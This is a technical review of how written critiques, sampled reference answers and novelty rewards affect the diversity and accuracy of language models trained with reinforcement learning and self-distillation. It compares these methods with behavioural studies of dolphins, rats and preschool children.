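The model solved 14 more of the 500 problems with the critique and other attempts than with the critique alone. When it had a critique, it usually repeated its success on a problem it could solve, but it did so less consistently when it had only the other attempts. The critiques may have made the repairs more reliable or led the model to the same repair each time, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

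Both sources of feedback also helped in full training.

| Average drop in performance | Chat and writing | Math | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 12.2% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Without critiques | 18.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Critiques mattered less than other attempts only on math, where the "critique" was just a statement that the answer was wrong, plus the correct answer.

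GOLF learned in fewer steps than a score-only method that used the same judge. On one chat test, it matched the other method's final result after 80 steps, a 2.25-fold reduction in steps, and on two others the reductions were 2.3-fold and 2.1-fold. However, GOLF generates eight revisions as well as eight attempts for every prompt. If the score-only method also made eight attempts, each GOLF step required about twice as many answers, so the saving in computation was probably much smaller.

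In chat training with a Llama model, entropy fell quickly under the score-only method but leveled off much higher under GOLF, with repeated surges. On two math tests, Qwen3-8B trained with GOLF solved more problems than both the untrained model and a GRPO-trained copy at every number of attempts from 1 to 128, and its lead grew with more attempts. Zhu and colleagues had found that GRPO left their model slightly behind the untrained one on two of three tests at 256 attempts, so GOLF may avoid a drawback of training on scores.

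The pass@k result, though, comes from the math training, where the critiques contained no explanation. It is good evidence for pooling failures and inserting successful revisions, but not for written criticism. The entropy result comes from training with full critiques, but on different tasks and a different model, so it can't show whether written criticism affects pass@k.

### Reaching answers the model rarely samples

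A score can only reward an answer that the model has already produced. Suppose a model finds a working method once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that it finds the method in eight attempts is less than 1%. If a critique raises the chance to 5% per revision, the chance over eight revisions is about one in three. Training can then make the model more likely to use the method without the critique.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on scores can leave a model stuck in the habit of declaring every problem impossible. Written critiques helped models escape such habits. Models generally did worse when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, so the critiques contributed more than a second chance to answer.

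Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a solution has L steps with S options at each. If the only feedback is whether the whole solution is right, the model may have to search through S^L combinations. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time, with at most S × L options to try. For five steps with ten options each, that means at most 50 options to try instead of as many as 100,000 combinations.

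The calculation assumes that each problem has exactly one correct solution. If a problem has two and the critic has only the first in mind, the critic may mark the point where the second departs from the first as an error. The feedback that makes the search efficient would then steer the model away from a good alternative.

### How a critic's tastes could narrow behavior

Some critic models learn from a single expert path through each task. In *The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote critiques comparing an agent's actions with that path, and a smaller model learned to write similar ones. With the smaller model's help, a Llama agent's average score on shopping, science and crafting tasks rose from 12.7 to 61.4. Yang and colleagues present critiques as a way to encourage alternative strategies, but these scores measure task success, not the number of strategies,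 so an agent could reach them by learning to follow the expert's path.

Even a mild preference can build up over repeated rounds of feedback. In the method that Luo and colleagues used, the ideal model after the first stage gives answer y with probability

π(y | c) ∝ π₀(y) × P(c | y)

where c is the favorable comment in the prompt, π₀(y) is the answer's original probability, and P(c | y) is the chance that the critic would make that comment about it. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common, but the critic would praise the first 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The odds between them become 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1. This is a much smaller change than the 148 to 1 that a reward gap of 0.1 can produce under a weak KL penalty.

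The second stage repeats the process on the model's new answers. If every round reached its ideal result and used the same comment, the odds would grow by a factor of 1.125 per round and reach 34 to 1 after 30 rounds in all. Real training wouldn't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows how a slight preference could nearly eliminate an acceptable answer.

Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect on answer length. When the favorable comments included praise for being concise, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. The researchers suspect that short answers earned praise for brevity, and training on them made the next answers even shorter. When they removed comments about length, answers grew steadily longer instead. A change in length isn't the same as a loss of diversity, but a critic's preference for one style or method could spread in the same way.

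More varied praise might slow this process. By default, Luo and colleagues used the same favorable comment for every attempt at a question. Choosing a different one for each attempt lowered accuracy from 35.3% to 34.1%. This loss looks acceptable if varied praise preserves good alternatives, but the comparison covers only accuracy.

Critique-GRPO and GOLF could also lose good alternatives because both add a revision only when the model's own attempts have failed. Suppose a question has four good solutions and a revision introduces one of them. Once the model can produce that solution unaided, neither method adds more revisions to introduce the other three. Training then continues with ordinary GRPO, which, as Lochab and colleagues calculated, tends to increase the lead of whichever correct answer is already most common.

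A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different critics, then check whether each copy's correct answers had become more alike and whether they reflected its critic's preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained one model with three different critics and got average accuracies between 46.8% and 48.0%, but these scores don't measure how similar the solutions were.

### Critiques based on written principles

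Written principles could limit the influence of a critic's tastes. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model critiques its own answers according to a written principle, revises them, and is then trained on the revisions. The effect on diversity probably depends on what the principles require. A rule against giving instructions for a crime excludes only answers that contain them, so it could remove errors without reducing diversity among acceptable answers. If the principle is to prefer the wisest or most thoughtful answer, the critic has more room to favor one style.

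Using several principles may help preserve diversity if they lead to different revisions. But if one model writes every critique and revision, its habits could show up whichever principle applies. For example, answers about contested topics might always gain the same disclaimer and balanced ending. Testing this would require measuring diversity among acceptable answers before and after revision. A drop in total diversity would be hard to interpret because the method is meant to remove harmful answers.

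### Human critics

Because models wrote the critiques in these training experiments, applying the results to human critics requires an inference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that human and model critics often notice different things. The researchers asked models to choose the better of two answers and explain why, then compared the explanations with human critiques. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same answer as people, its critique was flawed 26% of the time by this comparison, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed 34% of the time. Some of the flawed critiques missed a factual error, and others focused on minor points and overlooked the main problem.

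Wang and colleagues then rewarded models for making the same main points as the human critics, which improved the models' judgments. This could make model critiques more useful, but it could also pass on any tastes that the human critics share. The study doesn't show how human critiques affect the variety of a learner's answers. In Neuringer's 1986 experiments, people received advice and graphs of their performance, but their task was to be random, so the feedback was about variety itself.

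Human critics may narrow behavior less if a learner hears from many of them. One editor who dislikes long sentences could lead a writer to shorten everything, while the preferences of ten editors with different tastes would partly cancel out. What a learner infers from a teacher's omissions also matters. The preschoolers in the study by Bonawitz and colleagues seemed to assume that whatever a helpful teacher left out wasn't worth looking for. A student who reasons the same way about a critique can infer that whatever the teacher didn't criticize is fine, which could protect good behavior.

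## Learning from a reference answer or from a critique of one's own errors

Researchers can check whether a language model treats uncriticized steps as fine by using self-distillation, a training method that measures how feedback changes the probability of every token the model has already written. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The trainer adds feedback to the prompt, such as an error message, a critique or a correct answer.
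3. With the feedback in its prompt, the same model goes back over its answer and computes new probabilities for the next token at each point. It doesn't write a revision, as it would in Critique-GRPO or GOLF.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback toward the ones it had with the feedback.

Researchers call the model the student when it has only the question and the teacher when it also has the feedback.

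Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a simple example. They asked a Qwen model for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one that worked. The feedback was "Don't include n." With this in the prompt, the probabilities of most tokens hardly changed, but the model became less likely to end the range where it had. Each token's score is

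A = log π(token | question, feedback) − log π(token | question)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before it. A token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 scores −2.2, and one that stays at 0.9 scores 0. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same score. On a set of programming problems, self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%.

### Showing the model a correct answer

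The feedback is often a correct answer, which the trainer may draw from the model's own successful attempts at the same question. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) argue that this favors common solutions. The trainer is more likely to draw a common solution, and the model then gives higher probability to attempts that resemble it, much as preschoolers tried fewer actions after a teacher showed them one function of a toy. A correct but rare solution can therefore become less likely.

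They derive the ideal result of this training for a teacher whose weights don't change. It has the same form as the KL-penalized optimum for rewards, but resemblance to the demonstrations takes the place of the reward:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(E[i(y; d)] / (1 + β)), where i(y; d) = log(π₀(y | d) / π₀(y))

Here d is a demonstration (the correct answer in the prompt), and i(y; d) measures how much more likely the model finds answer y after seeing it. E is the average over the demonstrations that the trainer might draw, and β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Ideal reward training leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged, but self-distillation multiplies the odds of answer a over answer b by

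exp((E[i(a; d)] − E[i(b; d)]) / (1 + β))

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A twice as often as by method B, and seeing either method multiplies the odds in its favor by 4. The trainer draws A as the demonstration two-thirds of the time. With no penalty, the odds of A over B then grow by a factor of 4^(2/3 − 1/3), or about 1.6, from 2:1 to 3.2:1, even though nobody has marked B as worse.

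Nicolicioiu and colleagues also simulated a learner with 100 possible actions, divided into quarters. Actions in the first and third quarters earned a reward, and the learner started with a slight preference for one of these two quarters. With self-distillation, the learner ended up in a single rewarded quarter at every penalty strength, while with GRPO it kept both whenever there was any penalty. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers built the teacher to favor actions close to the demonstration.

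### Routes through a graph

A better test used a small Qwen model that had to find paths through graphs described in text. Four chains of nodes, each with its own theme, such as birds or fruits, led out from a starting point. Two chains ended at the target and two at a different shape. In the training graphs, some routes to the target were shorter than others, which could lead the model to learn only the easy ones.

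The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt at new graphs of the same kind, and better than GRPO on larger ones. But extra attempts solved few additional graphs, so its pass@k curves were nearly flat. It also used the fewest themes over 64 attempts, though this count includes wrong paths and therefore measures total diversity rather than acceptable diversity. In a third set of graphs, the researchers broke the chains to one of the two target nodes, and the model solved essentially none of them. They attribute this to its reliance on easy routes during training.

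Nicolicioiu and colleagues replaced the model's own successes with demonstrations of correct answers from other models, in sets that ranged from uniform to diverse, but the student's routes remained uniform with every set. In the example with methods A and B, showing each method equally often would have kept the odds at 2 to 1, so how often each method is demonstrated can't be the whole explanation.

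The teacher may also respond more strongly to a familiar method than an unfamiliar one. If seeing A multiplied the odds in A's favor by 4, but seeing B multiplied those in B's favor by only 2, equal exposure would still move the odds in A's favor from 2:1 to 2.8:1.

### Science questions and misleading entropy

The researchers then trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. In one version of self-distillation, they gave the teacher one correct answer. In another, they averaged the guidance of up to three teachers, each given a different correct answer.

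| Model and training | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% | 5.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% | 22.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% | 6.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% | 6.6 |

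Self-distillation improved accuracy on a single attempt, especially for Olmo, but the self-distilled models gained much less from repeated attempts. In materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo models also solved more questions within 16 attempts.

Pass@16 is a doubtful measure of good alternatives here because the questions are multiple choice. With four options, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from answers that vary between options rather than from a wider range of sound arguments. The graph results are stronger evidence because a correct path is hard to guess.

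On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, which suggests more diversity, but they solved fewer questions within 16 attempts. They may have varied their wording while giving the same answer. On the graph task, two GRPO models had similar entropy, even though one was trained with an extra reward for using different routes and used more of them.

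*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, concludes that entropy is not a valid stand-in for diversity and recommends pass@k. The multiple-choice problem suggests that pass@k should itself be supplemented, ideally with a count of different correct methods.

### A critique that follows the model's own steps

A reference answer usually differs from a correct attempt in notation, phrasing and order, as well as in anything the attempt got wrong. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) tested whether feedback works better when it follows the model's own steps. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard math problems in three ways:

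- Score only: GRPO, with each answer marked right or wrong.
- Reference solution: self-distillation, with a worked solution from a stronger model in the teacher's prompt.
- Critique: self-distillation, with comments from a larger model, QwQ-32B. This critic copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and finished the solution in the student's style.

The critic also had the reference solution, but its instructions described the solution as an answer key, not as the required way to solve the problem. Each trained model then attempted 30 other problems 12 times each.

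| | Score only | Reference solution | Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 19.7% | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| Most common answer correct | 26.7% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Solved at least once | 76.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The token scores may explain why the critique did better. In one example, the student's solution was entirely correct, but the reference solution gave almost all of its tokens negative scores because it reached the same answer by a different path. The critique gave them positive scores. In another example, which contained an error, the critique gave positive scores to the steps before the error and strongly negative scores to the tokens after it began, while the reference gave negative scores to nearly everything.

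However, when the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without copying it, the scores for that step turned negative, much as they did with a reference solution. When the critic copied a wrong step before correcting it, the scores supported the error. Kara and Ersoy think the model tends to continue text already in its prompt. If so, the critique protected correct steps by repeating them, not because the model took a lack of criticism as approval.

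The critique also loses its advantage when the student's attempt contains little to preserve. In a third example, the student guessed at values until it ran out of space. The critic wrote its own complete solution, and the scores were similar to those from a reference answer.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The critique-trained model solved only one more of the 30 test problems within 12 attempts than the reference-trained model. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result from any point in training. They chose that point separately for each measure, using the test problems themselves. Robert and Qader warn that on 30-question competition tests, two runs of the same model with different random choices can score up to 15 percentage points apart.

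Part of self-distillation's advantage over GRPO in Kara and Ersoy's experiments may come from the teacher's reasoning mode, which was on in both self-distillation runs while the student's was off. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, used the same model and the same pairing but gave some teachers no feedback. Those teachers' students still gained 1.8 percentage points in accuracy when tested with reasoning on. The gain was 3.1 points when the teacher's prompt included a polished solution and 1.7 when it included an answer to the wrong problem. The gap between critique and reference is less affected, since both runs used the same pairing.

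Zhang and colleagues also measured token scores on a larger sample of four attempts at each of 512 problems. On average, a full reasoning trace in the teacher's prompt favored correct attempts over wrong ones when the student answered directly, but favored wrong attempts when the student reasoned at length first. Kara and Ersoy's student answered directly, so the reference may still have distinguished correct attempts from wrong ones even though it discouraged correct steps.

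Training on critiques can also pass on unrelated preferences. Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, point out that a teacher may phrase and format its answers differently from its student, and that ordinary self-distillation passes on these differences even if the critique never mentioned them. To avoid this, they compare the teacher's probabilities with and without the critique and train the student only on the change.

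Whether language feedback works better than a score depends on the task and the model. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, found that language feedback helped with science and programming, but training on scores alone still worked best for difficult mathematics and for base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

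### When narrowing compounds

In self-distillation, a less varied student can produce a less varied teacher, which then narrows the student further. Whether this happens depends partly on how often the trainer updates the teacher. In the example with methods A and B, if the teacher never changes but the demonstrations come from the student's latest successes, the odds of A over B rise from 2:1 and level off at about 5:1. If the teacher is a fresh copy of the student each round, the odds rise to 3.2:1, 6.5:1, 18:1 and 63:1 over four rounds. These figures assume that every round reaches its ideal result, which wouldn't happen in real training.

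In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) found a similar difference in experiments with Olmo 3 on chemistry questions. Entropy collapsed when the teacher was always the current student, but not when the teacher's weights were updated at each step to an average of 95% their previous values and 5% the student's. A change in the student then takes about 14 steps to get halfway into the teacher, and this small delay worked about as well as freezing the teacher.

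The training loss also matters. Trainers can measure the gap between student and teacher with reverse KL, which lets the student drop options cheaply, or with forward KL, which strongly discourages dropping them. Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training with forward KL has converged,

entropy of student = entropy of teacher + remaining forward KL

on average. Since the last term can't be negative, the student's entropy can't be lower than the teacher's. It can still be lower than before training, because feedback usually makes the teacher more certain than the student was.

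In the chemistry experiments, reverse KL made entropy collapse even with a slowly updated teacher. A mixture of the two losses, which Hübotter and colleagues use by default, kept entropy stable. Results on grade-school math problems were similar. Each chemistry result comes from a single run, and the researchers measured entropy, not the number of different solutions.

Stable entropy doesn't guarantee that a model keeps good alternative solutions. For their science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues followed the setup of Hübotter and colleagues, including a slowly updated teacher, but their models still gained little from repeated attempts. Choosing the loss and teacher carefully may prevent the worst collapse without removing the bias toward solutions that resemble the demonstration.

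Updating the teacher faster can also make the student copy more of a reference answer's style. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a math task whose correct answers were in base 9. With a full reference solution and a frozen teacher, the student wrote 7% of its calculations in base 9. When the teacher followed the student at a rate of 5% per update, the share rose to 89%. With only the final answer as a hint, the share stayed below 4% at every rate, so the student kept more of its own way of calculating, but it also learned less.

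### Error messages compared with correct answers

Hübotter and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they trained a model on programming problems and varied the information given to the teacher.

| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy | Student's token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and other program output | 39.9% | 0.40 |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6% | 0.41 |
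| Both | 48.3% | 0.38 |
| Both, plus the student's own attempt | 44.5% | 0.23 |

Error messages preserved no more entropy than correct solutions did, but entropy can be misleading, so the models may still have differed in how many methods they used. Adding the student's attempt nearly halved entropy, probably because the teacher copied the attempt. Critiques like Kara and Ersoy's may have the same problem, since they also quote the student. Their critic quoted only correct steps, which should avoid reinforcing errors but could still strengthen whichever correct method the student already uses most.

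In theory, feedback tailored to each attempt should protect rare methods better than a sampled answer does. A critique of a rare but correct solution repeats that solution's steps instead of comparing it with a more common one. Critiques protect rare methods less after an error, because the critic then writes the rest of the solution and may follow the reference it has read.

Another option is to give the teacher a list of criteria. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) argues that a single reference solution biases the student toward one path when several are valid, whereas criteria allow any solution that meets them. Robert and Qader describe a method of this kind that preserved diversity but improved accuracy only modestly.

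They rank final answers as the riskiest kind of feedback and error messages among the safest, but acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this order. As of August 2026, they knew of no study that had compared all the main kinds of feedback in self-distillation using the same models and tests. The evidence that sampled correct answers narrow the range of a model's solutions is fairly strong, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters. The case for critiques rests mostly on Kara and Ersoy's finding that critiques disturb correct steps less. Nobody has yet measured whether a model trained on critiques keeps more ways of reaching a correct answer.

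## Rewarding novelty in dolphins, children and language models

In the graph experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave one GRPO model an extra reward for taking different routes, and it used more of them. Pigeons likewise varied their pecks when a lag schedule required it. In both cases the experimenters could list every route or sequence in advance, so a computer could decide what counted as different. Trainers who want a new trick, a new block building or a new joke have to judge novelty themselves or build something that can.

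### Two dolphins in Hawaii

In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, wanted to show audiences how they begin to train an animal. Guddemi (2023) retells the story in *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding*, drawing on a book by the head trainer, Karen Pryor. A rough-toothed dolphin named Malia entered the tank, got no cue, and slapped the water with her tail, apparently in annoyance. The trainers gave her a fish, and she kept slapping for the rest of the show. At the next show, they did not reward tail slaps. When she threw herself out of the water and landed on her side, they rewarded that instead. After 14 shows, the trainers were running out of ordinary behaviors to reward. In the fifteenth, Malia rolled onto her back and coasted about 15 feet with her tail in the air, which nobody had taught her.

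Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly repeated the procedure with a young, inexperienced dolphin named Hou and published the results in 1969 as *The Creative Porpoise*. Pryor and Chase describe the method in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (2014). A trainer and two observers watched each session. The trainer blew a whistle during the chosen movement, then gave Hou a fish. The researchers planned to reward a new kind of behavior in every session. In Pryor's words, quoted by Kuczaj and Eskelinen, "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable." This rule resembles a lag schedule in which the lag grows with each session.

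Hou started each session with whatever had earned fish in the previous one. When that failed, she often just circled the tank. Early in the experiment, she repeated one routine of leaping and circling 25 times in 12.5 minutes. This changed abruptly in the sixteenth session, when she produced eight kinds of behavior, four of them new. One was a flip in mid-air, which she performed 44 times. She kept producing new behaviors in later sessions. The trainers stopped after 33 sessions because the behaviors had become so complex that they were hard to tell apart and describe.

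That difficulty limits any rule that rewards novelty. If a trainer can't tell a new spin from an old one, some old spins will earn fish and some new ones won't, and the reward will no longer depend on novelty. The definition of a novel movement was also loose, covering anything outside the animal's normal swimming. Hou's behaviors all fell within the range the trainers knew from her species, while Malia's were unlike anything they had seen in any dolphin.

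### Whether the fish rewarded novelty

Behavior analysts have often cited the study as a demonstration that novelty itself can be reinforced. Holth (2012) argues in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* that the original report leaves this conclusion questionable. Holth suggests why in a companion article, *Variability as an Operant?*, which points out that varied or new behavior typically emerges during extinction when reward and extinction alternate, and gives the dolphin study as an example.

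Much of the record fits this explanation. Within a session, the dolphins repeated behaviors that were rewarded with fish. Malia slapped her tail for a whole show, and Hou made 17 tail slaps in session 15 once tail slaps earned fish. New behavior tended to appear after the previous session's behavior stopped earning fish. The trainers also broke their own rule by rewarding some old behaviors to keep Hou responding, shaping some new ones step by step, and giving her fish she hadn't earned. The study had no yoked control like Page and Neuringer's, in which a comparison dolphin would have received as much fish without having to do anything new.

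Session 16 is harder to explain this way, because Hou opened it with twisting leaps and somersaults, before anything had gone unrewarded in that session. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who observed the experiment, thought the dolphin had learned that no two sessions were alike, which no single session could have taught her. But Holth notes that extinction speeds up with repetition. After 15 sessions in which her old favorite behaviors stopped earning fish, those behaviors may have weakened almost at once. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from one dolphin's record.

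An experiment in Holth's laboratory shows the effect of a single reward more clearly. Rats could press any of three levers or poke their noses into a hole, and a response earned water only if the rat had made the other three since last making it. The rats learned to cycle through the four responses, earning water almost every time. The experimenters then hung a chain from the ceiling as a fifth option. One rat pulled it almost immediately and got water. That reward made the rat repeat the new response, and it pulled the chain several more times even though doing so would not earn water again until it had made the other four responses.

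Like Schwartz's four-per-key rule, though, this rule made random variation a poor way to earn rewards. Only the response the rat had gone longest without making could earn water. A rat that chose at random among four responses would have earned water 25% of the time, while a rat that cycled through them could earn it every time.

Withholding rewards was also hard on the dolphins. Bateson recalled that the trainer occasionally threw Hou an unearned fish, over the scientists' objections, because she thought Hou would otherwise stop cooperating. Pryor and Chase suggest ways to get new behavior without withholding rewards, such as showing the animal an unfamiliar object and rewarding any response to it.

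The dolphins' inventiveness carried over to their behavior outside training, and the trainers did not always welcome it. Malia and Hou opened gates to let each other out, and Hou began jumping over the partitions between tanks.

### Children building with blocks

Goetz and Baer (1973) used praise instead of fish as the reward. They counted how many different forms each of three preschool children built with blocks in a session. When an adult praised each form the first time a child built it in a session, the children built a wider variety, including forms they had never built before. When the adult praised only repeated forms, variety fell. The children got praise under both rules, so adult attention alone can't explain the difference.

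This rule was easier to satisfy than the dolphins' because it reset each session. A child could earn full praise every day by building the same ten forms, while Hou had to keep adding new behaviors.

Praise can also work as instruction. An adult who says "You made an arch, and that's different from the others" names the form and tells the child that variety earns praise, whereas a dolphin that hears a whistle has to work out the rule over many sessions. *Generalization Characteristics of Form Diversity and Novel Form Production Among Preschool Children* describes training that combined descriptive praise with demonstrations of unfamiliar forms, so it can't show what praise alone would have done. But the four children in that study seem to have learned something more general than a list of block forms, because their work also became more varied in other media, including ones quite unlike those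 used in training.

Transfer was weaker when researchers used lag schedules with autistic children, who may otherwise keep to one answer or one way of playing. Napolitano and colleagues (2010) rewarded six autistic children for building Lego structures that differed from their recent ones. According to The Transmitter's *Clinical research*, each child had a preferred combination of colors or shapes. Rewarding them with a favorite food or toy was enough to increase variety in two children. The others varied more when adults built different structures and suggested they do the same. When the researchers switched to similar-looking wooden blocks, only one child's structures stayed as varied. The others varied their wooden structures more once they earned praise for it.

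Children also differ in how strict a rule they need. Some vary their responses when each must differ only from the last (lag 1), while others need lag 3 or some prompting. Low lags can produce a routine, as they did in pigeons. Nergaard and Holth observe that most therapeutic programs use low lags, and that some learners have earned a reward on every trial. A child who answers "How are you?" by rotating through "fine," "good" and "okay" meets a lag 2 requirement, but the conversation may sound hardly more natural.

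A stricter rule doesn't always prevent this. Nergaard and Holth describe an experiment by Dracobly and colleagues in which children arranged four colored blocks and had to produce an order different from each of their last four. Most children varied their orders, but some kept to a longer repeating pattern.

### Scoring a language model's answers against one another

Holth gives the example of a small child who tells a joke, gets a laugh and tells it again. The laughter soon stops, and the child learns to tell a different joke. An ordinary reward model would keep giving the repeated joke its full score.

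Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make an answer's reward depend on the other answers. Their method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), has four steps:

1. The language model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores the quality of each.
2. A classifier trained on human judgments decides which answers mean the same thing.
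3. Each answer gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.
4. The method multiplies quality by diversity, and the language model trains on the product.

In the researchers' example, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug." Each differs from two of the other three, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes score 1.

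To see how this changes training, suppose six of a model's eight jokes are the same good pun, one is a different good joke, and one is a bad joke. The last two columns show how far each joke's reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes jokes above the average more likely and jokes below it less likely.

| | Quality | Diversity | Quality × diversity | Training on quality alone | Training on the product |
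|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The common pun | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.26 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Different good joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Different bad joke | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −0.12 |

Training on quality alone strengthens the pun that already dominates, while training on the product weakens it and strengthens the other good joke. Li and colleagues multiply the two scores because they are on different scales, and adding them could let one outweigh the other. In this example, adding them would put the bad joke (1.20) ahead of the common pun (1.19) just because it is unusual.

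The pressure eases as the two good jokes become closer in frequency. Ignoring any KL penalty, both earn the same reward, about 0.42, when the pun makes up about 53% of the model's jokes and the other good joke 47%. The bad joke earns at most 0.2, so it disappears. Without the diversity score, the pun could crowd out the other good joke just by being slightly better.

This is close to Nergaard and Holth's by-product account of pigeons on lag schedules. That account describes DARLING well, because each update only makes particular answers more or less likely. But a language model writing separate answers can't cycle through a few responses in order, as a pigeon can to meet an easy requirement, so it has to spread its probabilities more widely.

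### Results for quality and diversity

Li and colleagues trained two Llama chat models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from real users. They compared DARLING with ordinary GRPO and with two other methods that encourage variety. DivPO trains the model to favor the most unusual good answer over the least unusual rejected one. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives a larger reward to answers that the model was unlikely to write. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose each model's answers in a standard comparison, along with one measure each of diversity in meaning and in wording.

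| Model and training | Quality (win rate) | Different answers per prompt | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| 8B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6% | 3.53 | 93.2% |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
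| 70B, GRPO-Unlikeliness | 69.5% | 3.15 | 95.2% |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

As with pigeons, variety depended on whether the reward required it. GRPO cut the number of different answers the smaller model gave by more than half, while DARLING raised it slightly. The two other methods also preserved more variety than GRPO did, but their win rates were three to five percentage points lower, whereas DARLING's was no lower than GRPO's. Li and colleagues think rewarding diversity improved quality by making the model explore more during training. They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that change may explain some of the improvement.

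Across sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, the DARLING models offered better combinations of quality and diversity than the GRPO models, so sampling more randomly from the GRPO models would not have achieved the same result.

The diversity test used prompts that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than a balance among particular answers. It behaved more like the preschoolers whose variety carried over to other media than like the children who went back to old habits with wooden blocks. However, Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgments as the one that scored the diversity test, so the model may partly have learned what such classifiers label as different. A creative-writing test judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet offers more independent evidence. The smaller model's rating rose from 636 to 659 with GRPO and to 905 with DARLING, and the DARLING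 model did best on originality and avoiding clichés.

Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on competition mathematics, where DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k over training on correctness alone. Multiplying quality by diversity is especially useful here because a wrong answer has a quality of 0 and earns nothing, however unusual it is. Only correct answers gain from being different, so the method directly rewards acceptable diversity.

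### Variety during training and in the finished model

A model may explore many answers during training and still end up with a narrow range. In their work on outcome-based exploration, Song and colleagues tested a separate incentive for each kind of variety. To encourage exploration during training, they gave a bonus for final answers that had been rare over the whole of training. To keep the model's eventual range wide, they penalized repeating an answer within the latest batch of attempts. The bonus is closer to Pryor's rule, which depended on everything the trainers had rewarded before, and the penalty is closer to Goetz and Baer's, which started afresh each session.

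The bonus for rare answers is

b = min(1, √(1/N))

where N is the number of times the model has given that final answer to that question. An answer that has come up four times earns a bonus of 0.5, and one that has come up 100 times earns 0.1. Keeping count is practical in mathematics because even a large number of attempts produced fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average.

Song and colleagues wanted such a bonus because models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer of their training questions than they had before training, given the same number of attempts. With the bonus, models solved more of the training questions but did not consistently do better on tests. The researchers suspect that the bonus kept leading models back to answers already known to be wrong, because it rewarded rare answers even when they were wrong.

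They then subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward until it has come up four times and loses reward after that. This version improved test results too. It needed an exception for groups in which every attempt was correct, because otherwise the model would have lost reward for getting a familiar question right.

The penalty for repetition within a batch gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity in the finished model. Song and colleagues conclude that the bonus mainly helps accuracy on a single attempt, while the penalty helps when a user samples many answers. The two can be combined.

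Exploration temporarily lowered first-attempt accuracy in one case. After 100 training steps, a Qwen model with the adjusted bonus solved fewer problems on its first attempt than one trained in the ordinary way, but many more within 32 attempts. After 700 steps, it did better on both measures.

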